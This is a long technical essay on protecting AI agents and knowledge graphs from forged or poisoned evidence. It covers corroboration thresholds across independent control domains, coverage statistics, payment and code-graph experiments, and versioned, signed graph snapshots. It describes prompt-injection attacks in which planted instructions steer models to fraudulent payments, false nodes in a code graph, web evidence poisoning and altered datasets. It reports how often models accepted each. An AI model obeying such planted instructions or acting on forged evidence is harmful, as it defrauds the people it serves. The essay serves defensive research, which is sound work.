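Requiring separate control domains is stricter than requiring separate evidence roots. Two journalists at one newspaper who conduct separate interviews produce two roots, but anyone who controls the newspaper's publishing system can alter both articles. Pandey and colleagues found that counting roots is unsafe because a compromised source can issue several original records, each with its own root. Two false originals from one party were enough to satisfy a two-source rule. Pandey and colleagues therefore give each control domain one vote, however many records it issues.

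No known method finds the smallest hitting set quickly in every large case, but the dependency sets for a single fact are usually small enough to solve exactly. Repeatedly picking the domain that covers the most remaining statements can give too high a count. For example, if domain X covers three of six statements, Y covers the other three, and Z covers two from each group, this method picks Z first and then needs both X and Y, for a total of three domains when X and Y would have been enough. Overcounting overstates how much corruption the evidence can withstand, so Pandey and colleagues advise using an exact count or one that errs low.

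### How many domains are enough

Let *N* be the number of independent control domains that report on a fact, and let *k* be the corruption budget, the largest number of these domains that the attacker can compromise at once.

A rule that acts only when all *N* domains agree is safe as long as at least one is honest, because an honest domain won't agree to anything false. Two domains are therefore enough to protect against one compromise. However, a single corrupt domain can block every decision by disagreeing.

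Getting the right answer despite corrupt domains takes more domains. Pandey and colleagues' rule accepts a value if at most *k* domains dissent from it and no other value meets that limit. When at most *k* of the *N* domains are corrupt, the true value always meets the limit, because every honest domain states it. A false value has at most *k* supporters, so at least *N* − *k* domains dissent from it, and it can meet the limit only if *N* − *k* is no greater than *k*. When *N* is greater than 2*k*, only the true value meets the limit. Tolerating one compromised domain therefore takes three domains, tolerating two takes five, and tolerating three takes seven.

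No rule can do better with fewer domains. Suppose an attacker may control one domain, and the register names Merrowby as the owner while the auditor names Oskeld. Either the attacker has altered the register and Oskeld is the owner, or the attacker has altered the audit filing and Merrowby is. The agent sees the same records in both cases, so whichever name it picks is wrong in one of them, and it has to abstain. It would also abstain on the corrupted register file that an origin filter would have let through. An attacker who changed only the register would leave the auditor's record naming Oskeld, so the supplier application would go to a person.

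For the same reason, copies of a statement have to count as one vote. If the four statements in the table were counted separately, those from one compromised register would outnumber the auditor's three to one.

A disagreement can show that *k* was set too low. If four domains split two against two, a single compromised domain can't explain the split, and the system should abstain and warn its operators.

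Pandey and colleagues prove a more general version for actions that depend on several facts. An agent may act only if exactly one combination of values could be true given at most *k* corrupt domains. Considering the facts together can settle a case that checking each one separately can't. Suppose the register and the auditor disagree about Tarnbrook's owner, as before, but the register also gives an address that both the auditor and a bank contradict. If at most one domain is corrupt, it must be the register, so the auditor is honest and Oskeld is the owner. This inference is fragile, because a clerical error in the address would produce the same pattern. The researchers' system decides each fact separately, which is also safe but makes it abstain more often.

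When only one domain reports a fact, no counting rule can settle its value if an attacker might have compromised even one domain. Most of the real records that Pandey and colleagues examined had this problem. They propose a trusted anchor, a record that the system's owner assumes the attacker can't reach. Before an agent pays an invoice, for instance, the bank must confirm that the account matches the payee's name, and the account must be on a list the buyer drew up when it first took on the supplier. The manufacturer could use an ownership declaration that its own staff checked against original documents. The system still depends on trust in the anchor, because the thresholds can't protect that fact if an attacker alters it.

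### Testing the premises

The proofs assume that an attacker can't forge a statement from a domain it doesn't control. This is realistic for official registers and auditors, which can sign their records. But most news sites don't sign their articles, and one person can set up ten sites under ten names. Without a check on who controls each site, an attacker can raise *N* at will. The manufacturer could limit this by naming the eligible sources in advance, which in effect adds a vote to the approved list.

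The system should also specify in advance which sources must report. Otherwise, an attacker who can't alter the auditor's record could block it, and the remaining sources would agree. Pandey and colleagues fix the list of required sources and a transaction identifier before the agent reads any outside evidence. For ownership, the equivalent identifier is a company number, so that a genuine filing about another firm called Tarnbrook can't count.

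The dependency sets also have to be correct. They are fairly easy to compile for sanctions lists, which name the issuing authority and the legal basis, and Pandey and colleagues suggest reviewing them every quarter. News is much harder because a rewritten article may not reveal its source. The paper's safeguard is to put every statement of unknown origin into a single shared domain, so that a hundred untraceable articles count as one. An attacker who hides a statement's origin therefore only gets it refused. This is a sensible default, though it discards a lot of genuine evidence when record-keeping is poor.

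All the sources share one control domain, the software that reads them. If one model reads everything, a fault in that model or a malicious provider can change every vote at once, leaving effectively one independent source. Pandey and colleagues tested for accidental faults of this kind on 150 simulated payments, with five documents each. In each of six setups, models read 654 uncorrupted documents one at a time, and no two of those documents for the same payment yielded the same wrong value. That puts the rate of such coincidences below about 2 percent. The test didn't cover a compromised provider, and invoices with clear fields are easier to read than a trade-press story about a possible sale. The errors that did occur came from a vendor name written partly in Cyrillic letters, which the models sometimes converted to Latin ones, making uncorrupted documents appear to disagree.

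A second model helps corroborate a claim only if it makes different errors from the first. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) grades the chain of agents that passed each claim along, and gives no credit for corroboration when two chains share an upstream source or a model family.

The thresholds also depend on honest sources being correct, but honest sources are often out of date. If Merrowby really bought Tarnbrook last month, an audit filing from the spring will still name Oskeld. Under the rule, that filing looks the same as a corrupted one, so it either uses up part of the corruption budget or forces the agent to abstain. Comparing the dates that each statement covers would resolve many such cases. But an attacker can exploit that comparison by forging a notice of a recent change, so the newer date needs corroboration as much as the owner's name does.

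## How often independent corroboration exists, and what requiring it achieves

A rule that requires three control domains can act only on facts that three separate parties report. Pandey and colleagues counted such parties in two kinds of public records and found that few facts had that many.

### How many facts have a second source

Their first set of records was OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists from many governments and international bodies. It held 70,966 entities that at least one authority had sanctioned. The researchers counted each entity's sources twice, first treating every list as independent, then counting lists from the same jurisdiction or body as one, since a single compromise could alter all of them.

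| Sources for the entity | Every list counted separately | Related lists merged |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

About a quarter of the entities have the two domains an agent needs to detect one corrupted source, and about 15 percent have the three it needs to get the right answer despite the corruption. Both figures are upper bounds, because governments that impose sanctions together or rely on the same upstream data still count separately.

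The second set was 450 packages from npm, the main public store of JavaScript software. The fact to confirm was that a package comes from the code repository it names. Three records can support this: the npm registry's entry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a file in the repository that names the package. About 16 percent of the packages seemed to have all three. But GitHub's build service had produced all the signed records, and the repositories were also on GitHub, so anyone who compromised a repository could forge both the signed record and the file. Once the researchers counted these two records as one source, no package had three independent sources. Among 300 Python packages, 32 percent seemed to have three, but none did after the same correction.

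Comparing two records still helps. When the researchers simulated an attacker who changed the registry's entry, the repository's record conflicted with it for every package that had both, and their software approved none of the malicious sources. Software that relied on the registry approved all of them. A repository's age and popularity can't replace the missing third record, because they show that the repository is well established but not whether this package came from it.

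### Payments with one corrupted document

Pandey and colleagues also tested what their rules achieve when enough sources exist. Each of five models handled 80 simulated payments, determining the payee, account and amount for each from five documents. In 54 of the payments, an attacker had corrupted one document and added an instruction meant to steer the model towards a fraudulent value. In the unprotected version, the model read all five documents together and proposed a payment. In the protected version, the model read each document separately, and ordinary software, called a certifier, compared the values and either paid or abstained.

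| Model | Fraudulent payments, unprotected | Fraudulent payments, certifier | Needless abstentions, certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns cover the 54 attacked payments and the last covers the 26 clean ones, so the 3.8 percent in the last column is a single payment. Zero frauds in 54 attempts is compatible with a true fraud rate of up to about 5.6 percent. The proof behind the certifier's rules is a stronger reason to trust it than this test, which mainly shows that the rules work with models that make mistakes.

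The four vulnerable models followed the planted instruction every time they read the corrupted document alone. The certifier still paid correctly because the other four documents outvoted the corrupted one. When the certifier had only three documents and required all of them to agree, it could detect the corruption but not correct it, so it abstained. That version also refused up to 12 percent of clean payments, because a single misread name broke the agreement.

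Opus resisted a planted instruction, but an earlier Opus model accepted, every time, the planted facts in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' code graph. I therefore don't expect the zero in the first row to hold for a forged ownership record.

In a separate run, Pandey and colleagues compared the certifier with simplified versions of two other defences. One refuses any action whose key values come only from untrusted documents, and it made no payments at all. The other checks payments against a list of approved vendors, known accounts and a spending cap. With Haiku, this second defence let through 18 percent of the frauds and completed 29 percent of all payments correctly, against 98 percent for the certifier. The test setup favours the certifier because every payment had several sources. AgentDojo, a standard test of hidden instructions, supplies one source for each fact, so a corroboration rule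 would refuse everything in it.

### A second tool that contradicts the graph

A model can also compare sources itself if it has access to more than one. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked a code graph by planting nodes that described a nonexistent function for cleaning user input. With the graph alone, all three models accepted the false claim every time. The researchers then repeated the attack, but gave the models a second tool that searched the actual source code and found no such function.

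With both tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each accepted the false claim in none of 10 trials. GPT-5-mini accepted it in 2 of 8, with two more trials lost to errors. Most answers pointed out the discrepancy and recommended investigating it, but four of Claude's were mixed. If those four accepted the false claim, as the hedged answers did in the main test, Claude's acceptance rate would be 40 percent.

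The same paper reports a case with the opposite outcome. An agent saw the planted function in the graph, then queried the team's work items, where developers log their tasks, and found no mention of it. The agent kept its conclusion, explaining that "not all code changes are tracked in work items".

The explanation was reasonable, since work items are incomplete. A function that exists must appear in the source code, so its absence there is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. For the manufacturer, the absence of Merrowby from a commercial register's list of owners is good evidence against the sale once the filing deadline has passed. The absence of the sale from a newspaper archive is hardly any evidence against it. A useful second source is one that would have to contain the fact if it were true. The builder should pick that source in advance, because a model that finds nothing can usually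 generate a plausible reason for the absence.

Telling a model to be more sceptical did much less. Instructions to verify all tool results independently had no measurable effect. When asked to reconsider whether any of the data might be unreliable, the models doubted genuine data exactly as often as poisoned data, between 73 and 100 percent of the time. The source code helped because it differed between the true and the false case.

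The test was small, and its second tool gave a clear answer. An attacker could also plant a matching file in the source code, though that would usually have to get past a human reviewer.

### What the rule withholds

The main drawback of requiring corroboration is that the system withholds true facts that only one party reports. Suppose the manufacturer screens 1,000 suppliers a year, and their ownership records have the same coverage as the sanctions lists. As a rough estimate, requiring two control domains would withhold the records of 746 suppliers, and requiring three would withhold 851.

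Suppose also that five of the 1,000 applications depend on a planted edge with a single source. The two-domain rule stops all five but also holds up 741 honest suppliers, about 148 for each fraudulent application.

Ownership chains make this worse because every link needs its own support. If a quarter of links have two sources, and each link's coverage is independent of the others', only about 6 percent of two-link chains and 1.6 percent of three-link chains are fully supported. The real figures would be higher, since a corporate group that documents one link well probably documents the others too.

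Coverage of company ownership could be better or worse than coverage of sanctions, and the manufacturer would have to sample its own suppliers to find out. Requiring corroboration would exclude more facts about small companies, because a large company has audited accounts, bank records and press coverage, while the register may be the only independent record of who owns a small foundry. It would also delay new facts. If Tarnbrook really were sold, the rule would withhold the new owner until a second source recorded the sale, perhaps for months.

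The manufacturer could withhold fewer edges by requiring a second source only for new ownership edges. If 50 of the 1,000 suppliers changed owner in the past year, the rule would withhold about 37 of the new edges. An attacker might then backdate the false sale, so the rule has to use the date the edge entered the graph, which is in the provenance record, rather than the sale date given in the edge.

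The manufacturer still has to decide what to do with a withheld fact, and it has three main options.

**Refusing** is the simplest option, but it gives an attacker a new way to cause harm. In a simulation without a language model, Pandey and colleagues let an attacker who controlled one source try six kinds of payment fraud. The attacker never got a wrong payment through, but the certifier completed the correct payment for only one of the six kinds and abstained on the rest. A competitor could stall Tarnbrook's application the same way. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a defensive agent rejects the genuine products in a category along with the fabricated one.

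Labelling the fact as unconfirmed keeps it available, which suits a system that answers people's questions, but it is weak protection when the model acts on its own. Some models ignore such labels, as Llama did with the note in Metales and colleagues' test. The label also has to come from software outside the documents, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a statement even when the claim is unauthenticated.

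Asking a person is the safest option if that person can consult a source the agent can't, such as a certified filing or the auditor. At 20 minutes a case, asking about the 746 suppliers would take about 250 hours a year, and asking about only the 37 with new owners would take about 12.

For the manufacturer, I would have the clerk review any screening whose outcome changes because of a new, uncorroborated edge, and use a label everywhere else. The false Merrowby edge would go to the clerk because it changes a rejection into an approval. Most of the 746 would not, because nothing about their ownership is new or suspicious. The drawback is that a false edge added before the manufacturer adopted the rule would stay in use.

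### Manufactured agreement on the web

An attacker who knows the rule will try to supply the second source. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how well this works against agents that search for their own evidence. For questions that each required facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, they added reworded copies of one false claim to a collection of 21 million passages and left the passage with the true answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58 to 73 percent of the answers that an agent had previously got right.

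The copies worked mainly by keeping the agents from finding the true passage. Each search returned only three passages, the copies filled those places, and the agents stopped searching once they had an answer. In three agents the researchers examined closely, the share of attempts that reached the true passage fell from 53–72 percent with one copy to 20–31 percent with eight. When an agent reached it, eight copies misled the agent no more often than one. Forcing one agent to search at least three times reduced the share of overturned answers only from 69 to 56 percent.

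A corroboration rule that checks only what the agent retrieved can't detect that a source is missing. If the manufacturer's software instead queries the register and the auditor directly, it gets their entries no matter how many copies of the forged notice exist.

Yang and colleagues tested fairly small open models, but larger ones also have trouble with faked corroboration. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, gave ten agents shopping questions and planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 real pages. Even with a prompt that warned them about poisoned evidence, agents that saw the planted pages recommended the fake brand 28.6 percent of the time when the pages only asserted a false claim, 36.3 percent when the same claim appeared in a natural-looking guide or review, and 38.6 percent when it came with ratings,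 certificates and test reports that seemed to confirm it.

The warned agents found independent evidence about the brand in only about 17 percent of cases, whichever kind of page they had seen. Without the warning, agents did so in about 2 percent. The warning also increased token use by 24.5 percent on average and made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that checks before and after an agent's research reduced false conclusions but did not eliminate them.

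Extra false sources don't always make an attack much more successful. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents marked false material as verified in 45 of 60 cases when one publisher supplied all the reports, and in 47 of 60 when several related publishers did. According to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, researchers at Cornell Tech found fake products and services in 38 to 51 percent of agents' reports after the agents read one manipulated page, and in 62 percent after they read several.

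These results are consistent with the large effects found elsewhere if models differ in how readily they accept a single source, as they did in Metales and colleagues' test. Copies add little when a model already accepts a single report. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that research agents often fail to check the underlying records when a single plausible page answers the question directly. A model that accepts one page will not look for a second, so software outside the model has to enforce the corroboration requirement.

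A model may reach the wrong verdict even when two of its three sources are honest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave models three documents about each of 638 claims and asked for one of six verdicts, from true to false or uncertain. They then replaced one document with a genuine-looking one with key facts changed. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 50 to 39 percent. With the same model, a method that splits each claim into single facts and checks them one by one fell from 49 to 17 percent.

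Adding agents that read the same material does not help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

A builder who knows that some sources share an origin can limit their combined weight. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a formula that gives each of *m* related sources a weight of

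1 / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1))

where *ρ* runs from 0 for fully independent sources to 1 for exact copies. With *ρ* at 0.9, ten copies of the forged notice have a combined weight of 10 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.1 sources. However many copies the forger adds, the total never exceeds 1/*ρ*. But the limit depends heavily on the estimate of *ρ*. At 0.4, six copies already count as two sources and pass a two-source rule, so a builder who can't show that related sources are partly independent should set *ρ* to 1.

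### Claims that come back as confirmation

False corroboration can also arise without anyone planting the second source. In early 2024, a Swedish team invented a skin condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two fake preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Futurism reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were discussing the condition as real within weeks. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts that a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* then cited the preprints as genuine and was retracted after the hoax came to light. Software building a medical graph at that time could have found the condition in a preprint, a journal article and a chatbot's answer, all from the same hoax.

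*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a similar loop, "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites a claim that another generated, and the claim then appears to be confirmed although nobody has run a new experiment. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) warns that machine-written surveys may start citing one another in the same way. Both papers describe a risk but do not measure how often it happens.

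Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, showed how an attacker could start such a loop on purpose. They altered copies of five public datasets, on subjects such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and placed them where AI research agents would find them. The copies were private but looked public to the agents. The researchers asked three agents to research each subject, without mentioning any dataset. In 49.6 percent of 450 runs, the agent's report supported the false conclusion without caveats, and agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent. When an agent found both the altered dataset and the genuine one, it sometimes accepted the altered one and questioned the methods of the original.

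An honest scientist who published a report based on a corrupted dataset would add what looked like an independent finding. If ten scientists at ten institutions published reports because their agents had found the same dataset, counting control domains would overstate the independent support unless the graph recorded the dataset behind each report. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that knowledge graphs built from the scientific literature, which some researchers use to check models' claims, would inherit the corruption.

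Comparing sources did help when the agents did it before drawing conclusions. Gyevnár and colleagues had agents run five checks on each dataset, including searching for papers that cited it, looking for statistical anomalies and comparing it with related datasets. With these checks, no run fully supported a false conclusion, and agents flagged the manipulation in 77 percent of runs, though they still used the altered dataset in 40 percent. The two best warning signs were statistical anomalies and inconsistency with related datasets. An attacker who also altered the related datasets would presumably make inconsistency a weaker sign.

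### When two edges conflict

The manufacturer's graph may now hold one edge naming Oskeld as Tarnbrook's owner and another naming Merrowby. A company can have several owners, so the software first has to determine whether the edges conflict. A simple constraint may settle this. If each edge records a 100 percent holding on the same date, at least one is wrong, whereas holdings of 70 and 30 percent can both be right. Pandey and colleagues use a similar check for payments, which requires the invoiced amount to stay within what the buyer authorised. The check limits how much a false invoice can cost, but it doesn't show that an invoice is correct.

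Many systems resolve a conflict when the new edge arrives, which developers call write-time arbitration. The software keeps the edge with the later date or the higher confidence score and deletes or retires the other. This keeps the graph tidy and is often right, since most changes in ownership records are genuine updates.

An attacker can choose the date, as the KEPo attack does, and one contradicting message was usually enough to make Graphiti retire a correct fact. Confidence scores from the extraction model are no better protection, because they measure how clearly the text states a claim, and a forger can state a false claim clearly.

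The table compares four rules in three invented situations. In the first, a forged notice names Merrowby as the new owner. In the second, the sale is real but the register hasn't recorded it yet. In the third, somebody has corrupted the register's latest file, and an older audit filing still names Oskeld.

| Rule | Forged notice | Real sale, register out of date | Corrupted register |
|---|---|---|---|
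| Latest date wins | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Highest extraction confidence wins | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Probably wrong |
| Register always wins | Right | Wrong until the register updates | Wrong |
| Keep both and ask a person | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed |

The last rule never gives a wrong answer by itself, but it delays all three cases, including the genuine sale. With a third eligible source, the software could apply the threshold rule and settle some of the cases without a person.

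Write-time arbitration also discards the evidence needed to correct a mistake. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that once an agent's memory drops a statement's source, no later check of the wording can recover it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should show contradictions to the user instead of smoothing them over, and make them easy to check. The manufacturer could do both by storing the disputed edge as an unasserted proposition with its own provenance record. Agents would not treat it as a fact, but the screening software would detect that the ownership is disputed.

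If any edge could open a dispute, anyone who can publish a web page could repeatedly send a competitor's application to the clerk. The software should open a dispute only when the contradicting edge comes from a source on the manufacturer's list. It should also record the clerk's decision and the evidence behind it, so that another copy of the same notice doesn't reopen the case.

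## Snapshots: comparing versions of a graph to find tampering

After write-time arbitration deletes the Oskeld edge, nothing in the manufacturer's current graph shows that Tarnbrook had another owner. A snapshot from the day before the deletion would still contain the edge. Software can query a snapshot just like the current graph, and it can compare two snapshots to produce a delta, a list of the changes between them.

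### Backups, audit logs and validity dates

Many organisations already keep backups, which resemble snapshots but are meant for recovering from a failed disk or a botched update. They tend to store backups offline and overwrite the old ones, so looking up Tarnbrook's owner in the October graph could mean rebuilding a whole database, if the October copy still exists.

An audit log records each operation, the account that ran it and the time. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend logging every write to the graph and looking for unusual entries, such as a node created in an interactive session when a batch job normally creates such nodes, or a change to a security field outside the usual repair process. Investigators can identify a culprit from the log but not from a snapshot. However, the log covers only writes that went through the logged route. An edge that appears in the delta but not in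 the log must have entered the database some other way, which is reason enough to investigate.

Validity dates are the easiest to confuse with versions. YAGO, a large public knowledge graph, attaches dates to some facts, such as the period in which a politician held an office. As Massari and Peroni (2022) point out in *Time travel for knowledge graphs*, these dates record when a fact was true in the world, not when the dataset was edited. The Merrowby edge dates the ownership from 2 November, but the manufacturer's loader wrote the edge on 17 November. A clerk who queries the current graph for Tarnbrook's owner on 5 November gets Merrowby. The snapshot of 5 November gives Oskeld, the owner the graph held that day. An attacker can choose any validity date, but the date of a snapshot comes from the manufacturer's own clock.

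### Questions about past versions

*Evaluating Query and Storage Strategies for RDF Archives* presents BEAR, a set of test data and queries for systems that store many versions of a graph. Three of its query types matter most for finding tampering:

- One version: who owned Tarnbrook in the graph of 5 November?
- The difference between two versions: which ownership edges changed between 16 and 18 November?
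- All versions: which of them contain the Merrowby edge? If the answer is every version since 17 November, the manufacturer knows the period in which its agent may have acted on the edge.

If *V*₁ is the set of edges in the earlier version and *V*₂ the set in the later one, the added edges are those in *V*₂ but not *V*₁, and the removed edges are those in *V*₁ but not *V*₂. If the software also compares properties, it counts an edge with an altered property as one removal and one addition. Software that checks only which nodes and edges exist would miss an attack that changes only the properties of an existing record.

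A delta also omits any fact that was added and then removed between the two snapshots. Massari and Peroni's software, for example, cancels an addition against a later removal of the same fact when it computes the net change. If someone added the Merrowby edge in the morning, waited for the agent to approve Tarnbrook and deleted the edge that afternoon, the nightly snapshots before and after would be identical. Only a record of every individual change, such as an audit log or the history that Dibowski's software keeps, would reveal the edge.

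Comparing versions relies on unchanged things keeping the same names. BEAR gives permanent identifiers to unnamed nodes to make the differences easier to compute. The problem is worse for graphs that a language model extracts from text, because a second run over the same documents produces a somewhat different graph. If the manufacturer rebuilt its graph from scratch every night, the delta would be full of harmless differences. Adding new documents to the existing graph avoids most of them.

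### Storing many versions

Suppose the manufacturer's graph has 10 million edges, 10,000 edges are added or removed each day, and the company wants to keep 90 daily versions. There are three main ways to store them.

Full copies are the simplest. Ninety of them hold 90 × 10 million = 900 million edges, nearly all of them duplicates.

Deltas need one full copy plus the changes for each of the other 89 days:

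10,000,000 + 89 × 10,000 = 10,890,000

That is about 10.9 million edges, or roughly an eightieth of the space. To read an old version, the software starts from the full copy and applies the changes one day at a time.

With timestamps, the store keeps each distinct edge once, along with the versions in which it was present. If half of the changes are additions, the store holds 10,000,000 + 89 × 5,000, or about 10.4 million edges, each with a start and an end.

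The space saved by storing deltas depends on how much of the graph changes. If a share *f* changes from each version to the next, *n* versions take about as much space as 1 + (*n* − 1)*f* full copies. In the manufacturer's case, *f* is 0.001, so the versions take the space of about 1.09 copies. *Evaluating Query and Storage Strategies for RDF Archives* measured the three methods on Jena, an open-source graph database, and the table shows its results.

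| Test data | Versions | Change per version | Full copies | Deltas | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fast-changing DBpedia entries, daily | 89 | Under 2% | 421 MB | 44 MB | 24 MB |
| The same entries, hourly | 1,299 | Under 2% | 6,238 MB | 479 MB | 3,679 MB |
| The same entries, every change | 21,046 | Under 2% | 158 GB | 7.4 GB | Failed to load |
| Weekly crawls of public linked data | 58 | 31% | 230 GB | 138 GB | 83 GB |
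| European open data portal | 32 | 68% | 2,151 MB | 2,271 MB | 2,012 MB |

For the open data portal, the formula predicts that deltas would take about two thirds as much space as full copies, but they actually took slightly more than full copies because Jena builds separate indexes for the additions and removals of every version. Timestamps were compact for a few dozen versions but worked poorly with thousands.

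Compression saves storage with any of these methods. HDT, a compressed format that software can search without unpacking, reduced the full copies of the weekly crawls from 230 GB to 48 GB. Its main drawback is that changing a file usually means rebuilding it, but this hardly matters for a snapshot, which should never change.

Many systems combine full copies with deltas. If the manufacturer kept a full copy every 30 days, the 90 versions would take three copies and 87 deltas, or about 30.9 million edges, and no version would be more than 29 deltas from a full copy. On the daily DBpedia data, a full copy after every 4, 8 or 16 deltas took 137, 90 and 65 MB, compared with 44 MB for deltas alone. Pelgrin, Taelman and colleagues tested ways of deciding when to make the next full copy (*Expressive Querying and Scalable Management of Large RDF Archives*, 2025). One of them waits until the accumulated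 changes pass a threshold, which suits a graph that changes in bursts. Their system loaded new versions up to ten times faster than the earlier system they built on, which kept only one full copy, at the start.

A timestamp store can also record an edge's versions as a string of bits, one for each version. In *QuaQue* (Puget Gil, Coquery and colleagues, 2026), an edge with the string 011 is missing from the first version and present in the next two. To find what the third version added, the database selects the strings with 0 in second place and 1 in third. On the daily DBpedia data, the system answered queries 6 to 14 percent faster than Jena but used 4.7 GB of storage compared with Jena's 694 MB, mainly because of its many indexes. Puget Gil and colleagues accept that the extra speed may not justify the extra space where storage is limited. Sizes from different papers are hard to compare,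 since Jena needed only 24 MB for the same 89 versions in the earlier test.

### Reading old versions

Massari and Peroni timed three systems on the 89 daily versions. The figures are averages for queries that each looked for one simple pattern in a graph of roughly 40,000 edges.

| System | One version | Difference between two | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTRICH | 0.09 ms | 0.10 ms | 0.12 ms |
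| Time Agnostic Library | 204 ms | 138 ms | 350 ms |
| R43ples | 12.7 s | 32.1 s | 19.6 min |

OSTRICH is fast because it indexes every version in advance, but it then can't accept individual changes. Massari and Peroni's Time Agnostic Library works on a live database. It fetches the current facts about an entity and the recorded changes, then undoes those changes one by one in memory. R43ples also works backwards, but it queries the database again at every step. The library took only two to three times as long with 1,299 hourly versions as with 89.

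Dibowski's system at Bosch can restore a past version of the whole graph with one query, which selects every triple added before the chosen time and not deleted by then. Restoring 48,000 triples took 39 seconds on the Stardog database and 53 seconds on Fuseki. An investigator can wait that long, but an agent that consults an old version for every supplier would need a copy restored beforehand.

Massari and Peroni also found that the delta files distributed with BEAR don't match its full copies. They could reproduce the benchmark's published answers only by computing the differences themselves from the full copies. If the commercial register sends the manufacturer a monthly list of changes, the manufacturer should also obtain a full file from time to time and check the changes against it.

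### Making a snapshot tamper-evident

Someone who can write to the current graph may also be able to write to its history. Dibowski's design, for example, lets a builder keep the history in the same database as the graph. A snapshot is therefore much stronger evidence if the manufacturer hashes and signs it.

To hash a snapshot, software writes each edge and its properties as one line of text in a fixed format, sorts the lines so that storage order doesn't matter, and computes a hash of the result. Two exports may label the same unnamed node differently, which would change the hash. In 2024, W3C published a standard procedure for labeling these nodes consistently.

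A root hash built from the hashes of individual edges, as in Ouyang and Hou's append-only log, is more useful for a large graph. Combining 10 million hashes in pairs until one remains takes 24 rounds, since 2²⁴ is the first power of two above 10 million. An auditor who has the root can then confirm that the Oskeld edge was in the 5 November snapshot using only the edge itself and 24 other hashes, which total 768 bytes with SHA-256.

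The manufacturer then signs the root together with the snapshot's date and the root of the previous snapshot. Because each signature covers the previous root, replacing the snapshot of 5 November would break the chain at the next one. The accounts that write to the graph must not have access to the signing key. Whoever controls the key could still sign a new chain, so the manufacturer should also send each root to an outside party, such as its auditor. An attacker would then have to compromise that party's systems as well to replace past snapshots unnoticed.

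A signature on a snapshot, like one on an edge, doesn't show that the contents are true. For example, a signed snapshot from 18 November would contain the Merrowby edge.

### Showing a model the before and the after

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested whether agents could detect their attacks when shown a snapshot from before the attack alongside the current graph. One attack planted in the graph a nonexistent function for cleaning user input. The function was missing from the earlier snapshot, and the agents recognised it as newly created and flagged it as suspicious.

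The same defence failed against the attack that altered an existing function's record to show a security review. The table shows, for each model, how many trials ended with the model accepting the false record.

| Model | Current graph only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 of 30 | 28 of 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Even when given both versions, the models trusted the altered record 96.6 to 100 percent of the time. They treated the change as an ordinary update, because the properties of existing functions often change during development.

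That was a reasonable reading of the evidence they had. A difference between two snapshots shows that something changed, and roughly when, but a true change and a false one can look the same. If Merrowby really had bought Tarnbrook, the difference would contain the same edge with the same date. The Merrowby edge is new, like the planted function, but a model would probably treat it like the altered record because companies are often sold.

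A delta is more useful for deciding what to check. At a minute each, reviewing a day's 10,000 changes would take about 167 hours. But if 50 of the manufacturer's 1,000 suppliers change owner in a year, a delta limited to their ownership edges has about one entry a week, which a clerk could easily check against an outside source.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose automating such checks, which they call semantic differencing, but have not tested the idea. If a function's record changes from unsafe to safe, the software looks for a matching code change, pull request or work item. A real repair usually leaves traces in those systems, which would be missing if an attacker had altered only the graph. Because this is a form of corroboration, it depends on checking a system where a real change would have to leave a trace.

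### Reading from an approved snapshot after a delay

An agent can avoid the newest changes by reading from an approved snapshot that is at least a few days old and has passed the manufacturer's checks. A false edge can then influence a decision only if it goes unnoticed for the whole waiting period.

A one-week delay stops only the false edges that people or software find within a week of their arrival. If they find 60 percent, the other 40 percent get through. In the manufacturer's graph, perhaps nobody looks at Tarnbrook's record between the arrival of the forged notice and the application. A week's delay would then stop almost nothing, and a patient attacker could plant the edge a month early.

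The loss of freshness is easier to calculate. With 10,000 changes a day, a seven-day delay leaves the agent up to 70,000 changes behind, which is 0.7 percent of the graph. Ownership changes more slowly. If 5 percent of suppliers change owner each year, the chance that a given supplier did so in the past seven days is

0.05 × 7 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.001

If it handled 1,000 applications a year, the agent would see an outdated owner about once with a seven-day delay and about four times with a 30-day delay.

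Even one such case could be serious. If Oskeld buys an honest foundry on Monday, an agent that reads last week's graph will approve it on Tuesday. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by running the check on both the approved snapshot and the current graph, and having a person review the case if the results differ. At the rate above, genuine sales would cause at most a handful of such reviews a year. In a graph where the relevant facts change daily, such as stock levels or staff rotas, the two versions would differ constantly and the method would be useless.

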